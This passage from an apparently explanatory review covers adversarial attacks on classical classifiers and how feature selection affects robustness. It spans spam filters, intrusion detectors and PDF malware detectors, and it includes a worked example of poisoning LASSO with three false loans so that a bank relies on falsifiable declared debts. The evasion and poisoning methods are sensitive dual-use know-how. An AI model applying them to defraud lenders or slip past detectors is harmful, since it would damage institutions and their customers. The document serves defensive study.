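| How the bank checks | Chance of catching 3 forgeries in 10 | Chance of catching 8 forgeries in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifies two entries chosen at random | 53% | 15% |
| Looks at every entry and spots each forgery with 10% probability | 27% | 57% |

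The small model is safer when the bank spot-checks entries, because the share that are forged matters, but the large model is safer if the bank checks every entry, since what matters then is the number of forgeries.

Bao and colleagues also defended their measure by arguing that attacks on small models are easier to detect. They used maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how different two groups of cases are, and found that attacked digits were 10 to 100 times as far from the training digits as untouched test digits were. The distance between attacked and ordinary digits grew as the number of pixels fell.

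This inference has problems. The distance between two groups of ordinary digits grew at roughly the same rate, so the ratio between attacked and ordinary distances hardly changed. A detector has to tell attacks apart from ordinary variation, and it gains little if both grow together. Part of the growth also comes from the formula. The statistic uses a similarity score between pairs of cases, and for two identical records with the same value in every input, that score is 1/n, where n is the number of inputs. Cutting the model from 784 inputs to 10 therefore raises the score from 1/784 to 1/10 even without an attack. The study did not build a detector to test the inference.

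The kind of attacker may also explain an older result in favour of LASSO. Bao and colleagues describe an experiment by Fei Wang, Wei Liu and Sanjay Chawla (2014) in which LASSO models lost accuracy more slowly than models with an L2 penalty as the attack grew stronger. The attacker in that experiment picked inputs at random. Against a sparse model, a random attacker will often change an input that has zero weight, which has no effect on the output. An attacker who knew the weights would avoid those inputs.

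### Intrusion detectors with 12 to 123 inputs

The spam filters and the digit models were linear. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), a draft circulated for feedback, reports a much larger set of experiments on neural networks. These were used as intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network and flag malicious traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy asked whether a well-chosen design could resist attack without any added defence.

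The experiments covered about 2,200 configurations of neural networks on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a standard collection of recorded network traffic. The neural networks had one to five hidden layers and used 12, 30, 50, 75, 100 or all 123 inputs. A filter method chose the inputs by comparing how much each one differs between types of traffic with how much it varies within a type. The top 12 accounted for about 95% of total importance on this measure.

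The attackers used FGSM, PGD and a third gradient method that repeats FGSM in small steps, all with an L-infinity limit of ε. The numerical inputs were measured in standard deviations, so at ε = 0.5 the attackers could shift each one by up to half a standard deviation.

On average, attacks succeeded more often as networks gained layers or inputs. The increase with inputs fits the theory for linear models under L-infinity attack. However, several of the 12-input networks were easier to fool than the 30-input ones at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3.

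According to the draft, any attack on a model with only 12 heavily weighted inputs disturbs its most important evidence. This can't be the full explanation, because the 30-input networks contained the same 12 inputs and the attacker could move those just as far. The other 18 must have supplied evidence that the attacker could not cancel within the budget. In a linear model, removing an input lowers the L-infinity distance if that input's own margin is above average, and something similar probably happened here.

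The results on ordinary traffic support this interpretation. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious traffic the detector catches, and a perfect score is 1. With 12 inputs, F1 ranged from 0.960 for the shallowest network to 0.978 for the deepest. With 30 or more, every network scored about 0.995 or higher. Cutting the inputs from 123 to 30 therefore removed almost no useful information, but the further cut to 12 did remove some.

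elShehaby and Matrawy recommend a network with one hidden layer, about 30 inputs and the ReLU activation function, which passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero. At ε = 0.5, attacks on this network succeeded less than 30% of the time. Against networks with four or five hidden layers and all the inputs, they succeeded more than half the time, even though those networks had gone through adversarial training. This comparison changes the depth, the inputs and the training all at once, so it doesn't show that the small network would gain nothing from adversarial training, or how much of its advantage comes from having fewer inputs.

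ReLU's advantage may also be smaller than it appears. The draft attributes it to gradient masking, which means that the gradient is zero or uninformative in many places, so attacks that follow it can fail. A model that masks its gradients may still be easy to fool with attacks that don't use them. The study used only gradient-based attacks, so its results can't be used to distinguish real resistance from masking.

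The attackers also had advantages that real intruders lack. They knew every weight in the network, which the draft calls highly unrealistic because outsiders cannot query most intrusion detectors. They also edited the table of inputs directly instead of sending altered traffic. A real intruder who slows down a connection changes its duration, average gap between packets and packet rate together, and cannot make it use a protocol only partly. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that a design that survives a test so favourable to the attacker should do even better in practice. That is reasonable if the design's resistance is real, but if the network only masks its gradients, an attacker who ignores them might do better than one who uses them.

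### Which inputs to remove

McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues at the University of the West of England made a similar case for small sets of inputs in *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*. Using traffic from the existing CICIDS2017 dataset, they tested a detector that separates ordinary traffic from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests. FGSM, a method of altering inputs to cause errors, reduced the detector's accuracy from 100% to 58.57%, not far above guessing.

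They then repeatedly removed the input that FGSM had changed most and retrained the detector. Accuracy under attack rose to 78.63%, with no loss on ordinary data. Reducing the detector to about 50 inputs cancelled the effect of a weak attack (ε = 0.05). At ε = 0.10 this required a reduction to about 20, and at ε = 0.15 even 20 inputs were too many. This is again what one would expect of an L-infinity attack.

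The size of the improvement is uncertain because the results varied across the five test runs, by about 15 percentage points before selection and about 8 points after it, and the two ranges overlap. Plain FGSM moves every input by the same ε, so it is also unclear why the amount of change differed between inputs. The attacks also altered values such as the destination port, which McCarthy and colleagues acknowledged must stay the same for the traffic to reach its target.

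The researchers also ranked the inputs by importance and added them one at a time. Accuracy under attack rose and fell along the way, peaking when they added the twentieth input, the size of the smallest packet the server sent back. The 20-input model was right only about 85% of the time on ordinary traffic, much worse than the model produced by removing inputs. With fewer than five inputs, the detector was wrong about 40% of the time, and an attack could raise its accuracy by flipping wrong answers to right ones.

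In *Reliable Feature Selection for Adversarially Robust Cyber-Attack Detection*, Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024) compared two short lists drawn from 83 available inputs. One had 24 inputs, all about timing, such as the gaps between packets. The other came from combining five selection methods and had 26 inputs for the CICIDS2017 data and 22 for the newer HIKARI data. Because the lists were similar in length, the comparison tests which inputs are chosen rather than how many. The researchers never tested all 83, so their results don't directly show whether fewer inputs are safer.

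Their attacker knew the inputs but not the models' inner workings. The attack learned which values normally occur together and kept its changes within those patterns, which is more realistic than moving every input freely. It had 15 attempts. They tried it on random forests, on XGBoost, on LightGBM, another version of gradient boosting, and on the explainable boosting machine, a readable additive model. The table gives F1 scores under attack, in per cent, for models without adversarial training. The HIKARI columns refer to the improved version of that collection:

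| Model | CICIDS2017, 24 timing inputs | CICIDS2017, 26 selected inputs | HIKARI, 24 timing inputs | HIKARI, 22 selected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.0 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 10.4 |
| XGBoost | 0.1 | 14.7 | 0.4 | 67.8 |
| LightGBM | 0.1 | 48.7 | 0.0 | 66.1 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.0 | 21.4 | 25.8 | 57.1 |

The selected list did far better on both datasets, although it had two more inputs than the timing list on one and two fewer on the other, so the number of inputs can't explain the differences. An attacker probably has only one thing to manipulate when every input is about timing, while the selected list also includes other evidence, such as packet sizes and connection flags.

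For most models, adversarial training made a bigger difference than the choice of inputs. On CICIDS2017 it raised the scores under attack to between 74% and 86% with the timing inputs and to about 97% with the selected ones. It did not help on the original HIKARI data, where the models missed most malicious traffic even without an attacker. On a corrected version of CICIDS2017, the adversarially trained random forest did better with the timing inputs, scoring 99.5% under attack compared with 95.5% with the selected ones.

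The explainable boosting machine, the only readable model of the four, had no consistent advantage or disadvantage. With the timing inputs, it held up best on the HIKARI data before adversarial training and worst on CICIDS2017 after adversarial training.

### Combining inputs instead of dropping them

A modeller can also reduce the number of inputs to a model without discarding any measurement. Principal component analysis replaces the original inputs with fewer weighted sums, called components, that capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. Components ordinarily give some weight to nearly every input, though a sparse version of the method limits each component to a few.

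*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* compared the two kinds on handwritten digits and on grey-scale photographs of airplanes and frogs. A small neural network classified each image from 100 to 200 components. For the digits, a sparse component kept about 5% of its weights, so it used roughly 39 of the 784 pixels.

On the digits, an FGSM attack that moved each pixel by up to 0.1 of its range cut accuracy below 80% for the network with ordinary components, but accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse ones. At 0.2, the network with sparse components was still right about 70% of the time, while the accuracy of the network with ordinary components was close to chance. Sparse components had a smaller advantage against L2 attacks and a slight one against an attacker who could only query the model.

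The dual norm explains why the L-infinity advantage was the largest. If a component has an L2 norm of 1 and spreads its weight evenly, an L-infinity attacker with a budget of ε can shift it by 28ε when it covers 784 pixels, but only by about 6.2ε when it covers 39. An L2 attacker with a budget of ε can shift it by ε in both cases. Real components have uneven weights and feed into a network, so the size of the gap will differ in practice, but its direction is the same.

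These results weakly support using fewer inputs. Both networks received the same number of components, and with 200 sparse components of 39 pixels each, most pixels probably appear in at least one. Using more components slightly reduced robustness, so a shorter list may help, but the experiments did not include a network that saw the raw pixels. In a bank, components that are sums of inputs would also be harder to explain than the original inputs.

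### Whether the norm explains the disagreements

The table sets out the results by type of attacker:

| Study | Attacker | Measure | Effect of fewer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | Knows the model, changes a limited number of words (L0) | Partial AUC | Harmful |
| Bao and colleagues, digits | Knows the model, limited total change (L1) | Raw distance | Harmful |
| Bao and colleagues, digits | Knows the model, L2 | Raw distance | Little effect, except in the smallest model, where it was harmful |
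| Bao and colleagues, digits | Knows the model, L-infinity | Raw distance | Helpful |
| Bao and colleagues, all data | Knows the model, L1, L2 and L-infinity | Normalised distance | Helpful |
| elShehaby and Matrawy | Knows the model, L-infinity | Attack success rate | Helpful down to 30 inputs, sometimes harmful at 12 |
| McCarthy and colleagues | Knows the model, L-infinity | Accuracy under attack | Helpful when the most-changed inputs go first |
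| Vitorino and colleagues | Knows the inputs, makes realistic changes | F1 score under attack | Not tested; the choice of inputs mattered greatly |
| *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* | L-infinity and L2 with full knowledge, and queries only | Accuracy under attack | Not tested; sparse combinations helped, most against L-infinity |

The experiments disagree mainly because they use different norms to measure the attacker's changes. Removing inputs made models less robust when the attacker could change only a few inputs or was limited in the total change, but usually made them more robust when the attacker could change every input slightly. The results using normalised distances seem to be an exception, but only because dividing the distances favours small models.

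The digit experiment is the best evidence for this because it tested the same models against three kinds of attack, and their ranking changed with the norm. The other studies differ in too many ways to compare cleanly. The spam study used linear models with inputs that are either present or absent, while the intrusion studies that varied the number of inputs attacked neural networks with mostly numerical inputs. None of the data came from lending or medicine.

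In some experiments, even when the attack norm was the same, the result depended on how much evidence the inputs carried and how easily the attacker could change them. The 12-input and 30-input networks faced the same L-infinity attacks, and the 12-input networks sometimes did worse. The two input lists in the Vitorino experiments were almost equally long and faced the same attack, but the random forest became useless with one list and kept an F1 score above 60% with the other.

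A direct test would attack the 30-input and 123-input intrusion-detection networks again, but limit how many inputs the attacker may alter. If the norm is the main cause, the ranking should reverse, provided the larger networks spread their reliance over the extra inputs. If they still depend on the same dozen inputs, the extra ones will protect them no better than the last 19,000 words protected the spam filter.

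## Selecting inputs with an attacker in mind

Ordinary feature selection keeps an input if it helps predict the outcome, whether or not an attacker can change it. Several research groups have tried to choose inputs for robustness as well as accuracy. Their results depend heavily on what they assume the attacker can do, and inputs chosen to resist one attacker often fail against another.

### Counting the changes needed to evade

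Zhang and colleagues added a security score to the wrapper method. For a fixed number of inputs, they look for the set that maximises

G + λ · S

where G is the model's accuracy on ordinary cases and S is the average smallest number of changes that gets a malicious case past the model. The modeller chooses λ, which sets how much security counts relative to accuracy. Each round of forward selection then has four steps:

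1. Add each remaining input in turn, train a model on the enlarged set, and measure its accuracy on cases held back from training.
2. Attack each of these models by searching, for every malicious case, for the nearest altered version that the model accepts as legitimate. The average distance is S.
3. Divide each S by the largest S in the round, so that λ means much the same for small and large sets.
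4. Keep the input with the highest total.

In backward elimination, each round instead drops the input whose removal leaves the highest total.

Suppose a spam filter already uses a few words and three more are candidates, with λ at 0.5:

| Candidate word | Accuracy | Average changes to evade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "free" | 0.93 | 2.0 | 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 1.33 |
| "invoice" | 0.92 | 2.5 | 0.92 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 1.42 |
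| "regards" | 0.90 | 2.4 | 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.96 = 1.38 |

Ordinary forward selection would add "free", while the attacker-aware version adds "invoice", giving up one point of accuracy to make evasion harder. It would add "invoice" for any λ above 0.05.

The attack in step 2 is easy for some linear models because a formula gives the nearest evading case. For models with a curved boundary, Zhang and colleagues followed the gradient from two starting points, the malicious case and the nearest legitimate case, and kept the result closer to the malicious case. This search can miss the nearest evading case, so it may make a model look more secure than it is.

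They first tested the method on TREC 2007 emails with a linear SVM. They cut more than 20,000 words to 500 with a filter method that didn't account for attackers, then used forward selection to choose from those. In each of five runs, they trained on 2,500 emails and tested on another 2,500. They set λ at 0.5 because they would accept a loss of at most one percentage point in the share of spam caught without an attack.

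Without an attack, attacker-aware and ordinary selection did not differ significantly. Under attack, the attacker-aware lists always caught significantly more spam than ordinary lists of the same length (100, 200, 300 or 400 words). This was true whether the attacker knew the whole filter or knew only its words and had to train a substitute on 500 emails. But even an attacker with only the substitute could evade the real filter almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

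Both lists had the same length, which made the comparison fair in that respect, but it therefore doesn't show whether short lists are safer than long ones. The method chose words to resist an attacker who changes as few words as possible, and the test used the same kind of attacker. A list chosen this way could still be weak against small changes to every input.

In the second test, on malicious PDF files, the attacker could again only add keywords. Zhang and colleagues used backward elimination on 114 keyword counts, with an SVM whose boundary can curve. Attacker-aware selection again did better on average, but the results varied a lot between runs, and few of the differences were significant when the attacker knew the model. Against an attacker with a substitute model, the advantage was significant for sets of 23, 46 and 68 keywords once the attacker could add more than three.

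The method achieved this mainly by keeping keywords that are more common in malicious files, because this attacker can't lower those counts. Zhang and colleagues suggested using this preference as a quick filter that needs no simulated attacks. If applicants can add good entries to a record but not delete bad ones, a bank could likewise prefer inputs that count the bad entries.

They also tested whether the evenness of the weights could replace the simulated attacks. Across 200 linear classifiers, it had almost no correlation with the number of changes an attacker needed to evade the classifier. This is consistent with the good results of the infinity-norm SVM, because its training keeps the margins large as well as the weights even, and a model with even weights but small margins is still easy to fool.

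Simulating the attacks takes a lot of computation. Choosing 100 words out of 500 by forward selection means testing 45,050 candidate sets. With five rounds of training and testing for each set, that makes 225,250 models to train and attack. A bank that chooses its inputs once every few years could probably manage the computation for a small scorecard.

A successor, *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026), combines feature selection with extra training data and randomised classifiers. It reports better resistance to evasion and strong accuracy on ordinary cases, but does not compare the method with other designs built to resist attack. An ensemble combines several models, so it lacks the single readable formula that makes a scorecard attractive.

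### Rewarding a program for resisting noise

Wang and colleagues avoided running most of the simulated attacks by testing inputs with random noise. Their method, Robusta, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent starts with no inputs and chooses from six ranked lists. Three rank the inputs by how well they predict the outcome, and the other three combine those rankings with a robustness score.

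At each step the agent takes the next input from one of the lists. Robusta then trains a classifier on the inputs chosen so far and measures two errors: the share of clean cases the classifier gets wrong, and how often noise makes it misclassify cases it had got right. The agent earns a reward when the sum of the two errors falls. It discards inputs that make the errors much worse, and stops adding inputs after several more bring no improvement. It then starts again with an empty set, and over thousands of steps learns which lists to draw from.

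Testing with noise takes little computation and works with any type of classifier, whereas calculating a neural network's exact distance to the threshold is too slow in general. But noise moves the score much less than an attacker can. In a linear model with 100 equal weights, independent noise of typical size ε in every input mostly cancels out and moves the score by about 10ε times the weight. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the worst direction moves the score by 100ε times the weight. With four inputs the figures are 2ε and 4ε, so noise is a better guide to the effect of an attack when a model has few inputs.

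The robustness score does use real attacks. It is based on integrated gradients, which multiply the change in each input by the average gradient along the path from the original case to the attacked one. This estimates how much each input contributed to the attack. Wang and colleagues tested the score on handwritten digits by restoring 40 of the attacked pixels to their original values. This corrected about 90% of the errors when they chose the pixels with the highest scores, about 50% when they chose pixels at random, and none when they chose those with the lowest scores.

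They compared Robusta with other ways of choosing inputs on SpamBase, using a two-layer neural network as the classifier each time:

| Selection method | Inputs | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability selection | 22 | 91.7% | 18.10% |
| Mutual information | 4 | 85.10% | 14.03% |
| Concrete autoencoder | 4 | 80.36% | 49.73% |
| LASSO | 4 | 80.06% | 55.36% |
| Robusta | 4 | 77.27% | 68.03% |

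Mutual information measures how much an input reveals about the outcome. A concrete autoencoder is a neural network trained to find a few inputs from which it can reconstruct the rest.

Robusta was the most accurate model under attack but the least accurate otherwise. Its 77% is less impressive given that about 61% of the emails in the standard SpamBase collection are legitimate. If the test emails had the same mix, a filter that let everything through would be right about 61% of the time, and no attack could lower that score because the filter uses no inputs. Under attack, it would beat LASSO and come within about 7 points of Robusta, despite blocking no spam.

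The value of Robusta's trade-off depends on how common attacks are. On these figures, it makes fewer errors than stability selection only if attackers alter more than about 22% of emails, and fewer than LASSO only if they alter more than about 18%. A bank that catches one forged application in a thousand would probably not give up 14 points of ordinary accuracy for this protection.

Wang and colleagues trained a second copy of each classifier separately, attacked the copy, and used the altered cases against the original. An attacker who knew the original's weights would probably do more damage. For most rival methods, the researchers searched for the best number of inputs only near the number Robusta had chosen, so those methods might do better with more inputs.

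Robusta improved accuracy under attack by up to 22 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, though its lead against the FGSM attack was only about 7 points. The inputs were the internal outputs of two ResNet-18 image networks, one trained normally and the other trained to resist attacks. An agent could gain a lot just by preferring outputs from the second network, so the result is weak evidence about choosing among raw facts about a borrower or patient.

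Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues (2021), in *Less is More*, also selected signals inside an image network, but chose a new set for each image. Their method ignores the 50 signals that differ most between the image it receives and a reference version. When the reference was the original, unattacked image, the network correctly classified 81.63% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 47.33% for ordinary adversarial training. A real defender never has the original, and accuracy under attack fell to 63.4% when the method had to construct a reference from the attacked image. The network still takes in every pixel, so an attacker can change as many inputs as without the method.

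### Stable and robust selections

Stability selection did badly under attack because it doesn't test whether the model is robust, meaning that its decisions hardly change when an attacker alters an application. It draws many random samples from the training data, runs a method such as LASSO on each, and keeps the inputs chosen most often. This favors a stable selection, one that would hardly change if the bank had collected a slightly different set of past loans.

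Self-reported income could easily be stable without being robust. Most past borrowers reported it honestly, so it may predict repayment in every sample the bank draws, but a new applicant can easily enter a false figure. A robust selection can also be unstable. If two credit agencies hold nearly identical court records that applicants can't forge, LASSO might pick one agency's records in some samples and the other's in the rest.

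Wang and colleagues concluded that stability and robustness may be independent. Their SpamBase evidence is hard to interpret because stability selection couldn't produce a short list and kept 22 inputs, while Robusta used four. More inputs usually make a model weaker against the L-infinity attacks they used. But selection by mutual information also kept four inputs and did even worse under attack than stability selection, so the number of inputs can't fully explain why stability selection did worse than Robusta.

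The attack was also much harder to carry out on 22 inputs than on four. Most inputs in SpamBase record what percentage of an email a particular word makes up, and the attacker could change each by about 3 percentage points. If all the inputs were words, raising 22 of them by that much would fill 69% of the email, while raising four would fill 13%. Adding 22 words at that rate would leave little room for the advertisement, so the comparison probably exaggerates how easily a real spammer could defeat the 22-input filter.

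Zhang and colleagues had suggested looking for a link between stability and security, partly to avoid having to simulate attacks. The SpamBase results are discouraging. Stability is still useful to a bank, because if a scorecard's inputs change with each refit, the scorecard is hard to validate and the bank gives applicants inconsistent reasons for its decisions.

### Switching to an equivalent input

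An attacker may lose nothing by avoiding an input that the model uses. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) studies spammers who replace a word with a synonym, such as "cash" for "money", or with a misspelling. If the filter has "money" as an input but not "cash", a spammer who writes "cash" gets the same message through. Feature selection creates such gaps when it discards inputs that nearly duplicate the ones it keeps.

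Earlier models of attackers assumed that every input they changed took effort. Li and Vorobeychik instead grouped interchangeable inputs and counted only the effort of the easiest change within each group. On emails from Enron, an American energy company, this greatly reduced the effort needed for evasion, and larger groups reduced it further. A bank that assumes every change takes an applicant effort may therefore overestimate the safety of its model.

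They then trained four types of classifier on varying numbers of inputs, from 5 to 1,000 words for the Enron emails. The attacker could learn about the filter only by querying it and had a limited budget for queries and changes. The classifiers tended to need more inputs to reach their lowest error under attack than without one, even when the attacker could not use substitutes. Substitution could increase the errors further.

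Li and Vorobeychik proposed merging equivalent inputs into one. A spam filter could have a single input for whether an email mentions money in any form, which keeps the list of inputs short and still registers "cash" when a spammer uses it in place of "money". In lending, an applicant might move debt from a credit card to a buy-now-pay-later account. A model that uses total debt instead of card balances alone would still count it, as long as the bank could see all the accounts. Merging often beat specialised defences on the Enron emails but did relatively poorly on a second collection, Ling-spam.

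In their other method, the number of inputs depends partly on the attacker. The method trains a linear model with a LASSO penalty, finds the best response for each of a set of typical attackers, adds those responses to the training problem, and repeats until no new attacks appear. It had lower error under attack than the alternatives on all three datasets, although the attackers in the test behaved as the method assumed. The model used more inputs as the attackers' query budget grew, which suggests that a short list becomes less suitable as attackers get stronger.

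Later work tries to guarantee resistance to substitution. *SAFER* (2020) certifies a text classifier's decision when no replacement of words with listed synonyms can change it. The guarantee covers only the listed synonyms, so a misspelling that is not on the list can still change the decision.

### Inputs that malware cannot change

Attackers can't replace some inputs because the attack depends on them. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) called an input conserved if changing it alone stops the malware from working. The amount requested may be an equivalent in lending, since a fraudster who wants $50,000 can't get it by asking for $5,000.

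To find conserved inputs in malicious PDF files, the researchers deleted the objects in each file one at a time and opened the result on an isolated test system. If the malware still worked, the corresponding input was not conserved. They then replaced the remaining objects with harmless ones and ran the files again. Combining the results from many files left 8 conserved inputs out of 6,087 for a detector called SL2013. Each of its inputs records whether a file contains a particular path through its nested objects.

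The main attack used EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real files. It keeps the variants that still do harm and that the detector rates as least suspicious, then alters them again, for up to 20 generations. This is more realistic than changing the model's input values directly, because every successful attack is a working malicious file.

SL2013 stopped EvadeML on only 16 of 100 test files, while a version using just the 8 conserved inputs stopped it every time. When Tong and colleagues used a LASSO-type penalty to choose 8 inputs, only 3 of those chosen were conserved, and the resulting detector was easy to evade. To include all 8 conserved inputs, they had to relax the penalty until 510 inputs were kept. Inputs that predict well often reflect an attacker's laziness, such as leaving out an author name, which the attacker can easily fix.

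A detector with only one input, whether a PDF file contained JavaScript code, was robust to EvadeML. But it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless files and missed 14% of malicious ones. A detector that used all 8 conserved inputs still missed 11% at the same rate of false alarms, which Tong and colleagues considered impractical.

Other attacks also defeated the conserved inputs. One, another form of substitution, hid JavaScript in paths that the detector ignored because they were rare in ordinary files. In an attack on PDFRate, a detector based on file contents, Tong and colleagues wrote names such as "JavaScript" in a numerical code that the detector did not recognise. The version of PDFRate that used only conserved inputs then detected none of the malicious files.

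Merging similar inputs did not help either. Hidost, a later version of SL2013, merges equivalent paths into 961 inputs to make evasion harder, but it stopped EvadeML on only 2 of the 100 files. Both detectors are so weak that the difference between them hardly matters, but the result does not support the idea that a shorter list of inputs is safer.

The best results came from keeping all the inputs and using what the researchers knew about the conserved ones during adversarial training. The table gives the percentage of test files on which each detector stopped EvadeML:

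| Version | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 2% |
| Trained on simulated attacks that can change any input | 62% | 70% |
| Trained on simulated attacks that cannot change conserved inputs | 87% | 100% |
| Trained on EvadeML's own attacks | 96% | 98% |

Training on EvadeML itself did slightly better for SL2013, but detectors trained this way did poorly against MalGAN, an attack that uses neural networks to decide what to add to a file. In most cases they stopped none of its attempts. Detectors trained with the conserved inputs held fixed stopped them all, and lost little accuracy on ordinary files, where their AUC stayed at about 99.8% or higher.

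*DeepTrust* (2025) likewise keeps all the inputs to an Android malware detector, and selects only which ones to alter during adversarial training. Altering the inputs with the steepest gradients gave the most robust models, and worked better than altering inputs at random. In most settings, this training didn't reduce performance on ordinary apps.

Research on tabular data is moving towards similarly realistic attacks. *CaFA* (2025), a system for testing neural networks on tables, looks for attacks that take little effort and respect the data's rules. However, Tong and colleagues defined conserved inputs only for yes-or-no data, and suspected that meaningful ones would be harder to find among continuous quantities, which include most of the figures on a loan application.

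## Poisoning the data that selects the inputs

LASSO and similar methods use past cases to choose a model's inputs, so an attacker who can add to or alter those cases can influence the choice. The attacker may want to ruin the model, or to get the modeller to pick inputs that are easy to falsify later. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, described both aims and tested the first.

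### Three false loans

Suppose a bank wants to predict how far borrowers will fall behind on their repayments. It has data on 100 past loans and two candidate inputs, the debts on an applicant's credit record and the debts the applicant declares on the form. It measures both inputs and the arrears in standard deviations from their averages. The two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. Recorded debts have a correlation of 0.5 with arrears and declared debts 0.45, and declared debts add no information once the model includes recorded debts.

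Suppose the model's total error is half the sum of its squared errors, and LASSO's λ is 10. To decide whether to add an input, LASSO multiplies the input's value for each loan by the model's error on that loan, then adds up the products. The input gets a weight only if the absolute value of this sum exceeds λ. When recorded debts are the only input in the model, their weight is (50 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.40. The sum for declared debts is then 45 − 90 × 0.40 = 9, just below λ, so LASSO leaves them out.

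A dishonest broker would prefer the bank to use declared debts, because clients can lie about them. The broker finds three borrowers whose recorded debts are one standard deviation below average. They declare debts one standard deviation above average, get their loans, and then fall two standard deviations further behind on repayments than the average borrower.

| | 100 honest loans | With three false loans |
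|---|---|---|
| Sum of recorded debts × arrears | 50 | 44 |
| Sum of declared debts × arrears | 45 | 51 |
| Sum of recorded × declared debts | 90 | 87 |
| LASSO weight on recorded debts | 0.40 | 0 |
| LASSO weight on declared debts | 0 | 0.40 |
| Ridge weight on recorded debts | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Ridge weight on declared debts | 0.11 | 0.37 |

LASSO now keeps declared debts and drops recorded ones, although the false loans make up less than 3% of the data. An accuracy test might not reveal the problem, since the model still explains about 20% of the variation in arrears on the honest loans, down from 24%.

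The ridge figures are for a penalty of 5 times the sum of the squared weights. Ridge keeps both inputs, but a client who understates their debts gains almost as much as under LASSO. A ridge penalty ten times as strong would give declared debts a weight of 0.14 before the attack and 0.19 after it, so the client would gain about half as much by lying.

### Malicious PDF files

With more inputs, an attacker needs a program to find the most damaging false cases. Xiao and colleagues wrote one that starts with a few false cases, trains the model on honest and false cases together, and calculates how the error on the honest cases would change if one false case moved slightly. This calculation is difficult because moving a case also changes the model's weights. They assumed that the conditions that hold at LASSO's solution still hold as the case moves, which let them find the change in the weights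 by solving a set of linear equations. The program moves each false case in turn in the direction that raises the error, retrains, and repeats until the error stops rising.

The researchers tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files that used LASSO, ridge or the elastic net, which mixes the LASSO and ridge penalties. The candidate inputs were counts of 114 keywords. They trained each detector on 300 unpoisoned files plus at most 75 poisoned ones (20% of the training set) and tested it on another 5,000 files. They averaged the results over five runs.

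LASSO's error rate rose from about 2% to 20%, and the other two methods did slightly better. A cruder attack, which copied random training files and reversed their labels, did much less damage. The attacker did not need the detector's own training data, because false files designed using a separate set of 300 files worked about as well.

To measure the effect on the choice of inputs, Xiao and colleagues used a stability index that Ludmila Kuncheva had proposed in 2007. It compares two lists of equal length:

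stability index = (r × d − k²) ÷ (k × (d − k))

Here d is the number of candidate inputs, k is the length of each list, and r is the number of inputs that appear on both lists. Two lists of 30 keywords drawn at random from 114 share about eight on average, which gives an index of about zero. Identical lists score 1, and lists that share 20 keywords score 0.55.

The researchers compared the 30 keywords with the largest weights before and after poisoning, and did the same for the top 50. The index quickly fell towards zero, especially for LASSO and the elastic net. With less than 5% of the data poisoned, LASSO's list overlapped with the original little more than a random list would.

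Xiao and colleagues' index measures how much the list of inputs changed, not whether the attacker got the inputs they wanted, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that an attacker can control the selection almost completely. Their attack was also designed only to raise the model's error. A low index doesn't always mean that the model has become much less accurate. In the loan example, LASSO replaced its only input and lost about four percentage points of explained variation.

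### Whether larger sets of inputs resist poisoning

Ridge's list of selected inputs changed less than LASSO's. Xiao and colleagues suggested that this was because ridge selected more inputs and spread its weights more evenly, so that each training case had less influence on the ranking. Evenly spread weights also make some evasion attacks harder.

They used the distinction between variance and bias to explain why LASSO's usual strengths did not help. Variance is error from the accidents of a particular sample, and bias is error that pushes the model the same way in every sample. LASSO uses few inputs, which reduces variance but increases bias. This works well against random mistakes, such as typing errors, which tend to cancel out. But a poisoner's false cases all push the model in the same direction, so they add to the bias.

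They therefore favoured larger sets of inputs, but the experiment only weakly supports this advice. Ridge differed from LASSO in both the number of inputs and the evenness of the weights, so either could explain its advantage. Ridge's error rate, the measure that matters most to a user, was also only slightly lower than LASSO's under the heaviest attack.

### An attacker who edits the records

*On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) gives better evidence that an attacker can control which inputs LASSO picks. The attacker sees the whole dataset and alters existing values instead of adding cases, with a limit on the total size of the changes. The attacker chooses some inputs to promote and some to suppress, and tries to leave the other weights unchanged so that the tampering is harder to notice.

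The LASSO penalty has a kink at zero, where an input enters or leaves the model, so its gradient is undefined there. To get around this, Li and colleagues replaced the penalty with a smooth approximation, which they brought closer to the real penalty in stages. They could then calculate how each value in the data affects each weight, and change the data in small steps within the budget.

They tested the attack on 60 samples of gasoline, using the intensity of light at 401 wavelengths to predict the octane rating. Neighbouring wavelengths carry much the same information, so many of LASSO's possible inputs are near-substitutes. The attack suppressed two important wavelengths, gave weight to two that previously had none, and hardly changed the weights of two others that the researchers wanted to protect. On the test samples, the share of variation in octane that the model explained fell from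 97.9% to 69.4%.

Only someone who can rewrite records, such as an employee of the bank or its data supplier, would have such precise control. The test set also had only about 12 samples, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### What the attacker has to know

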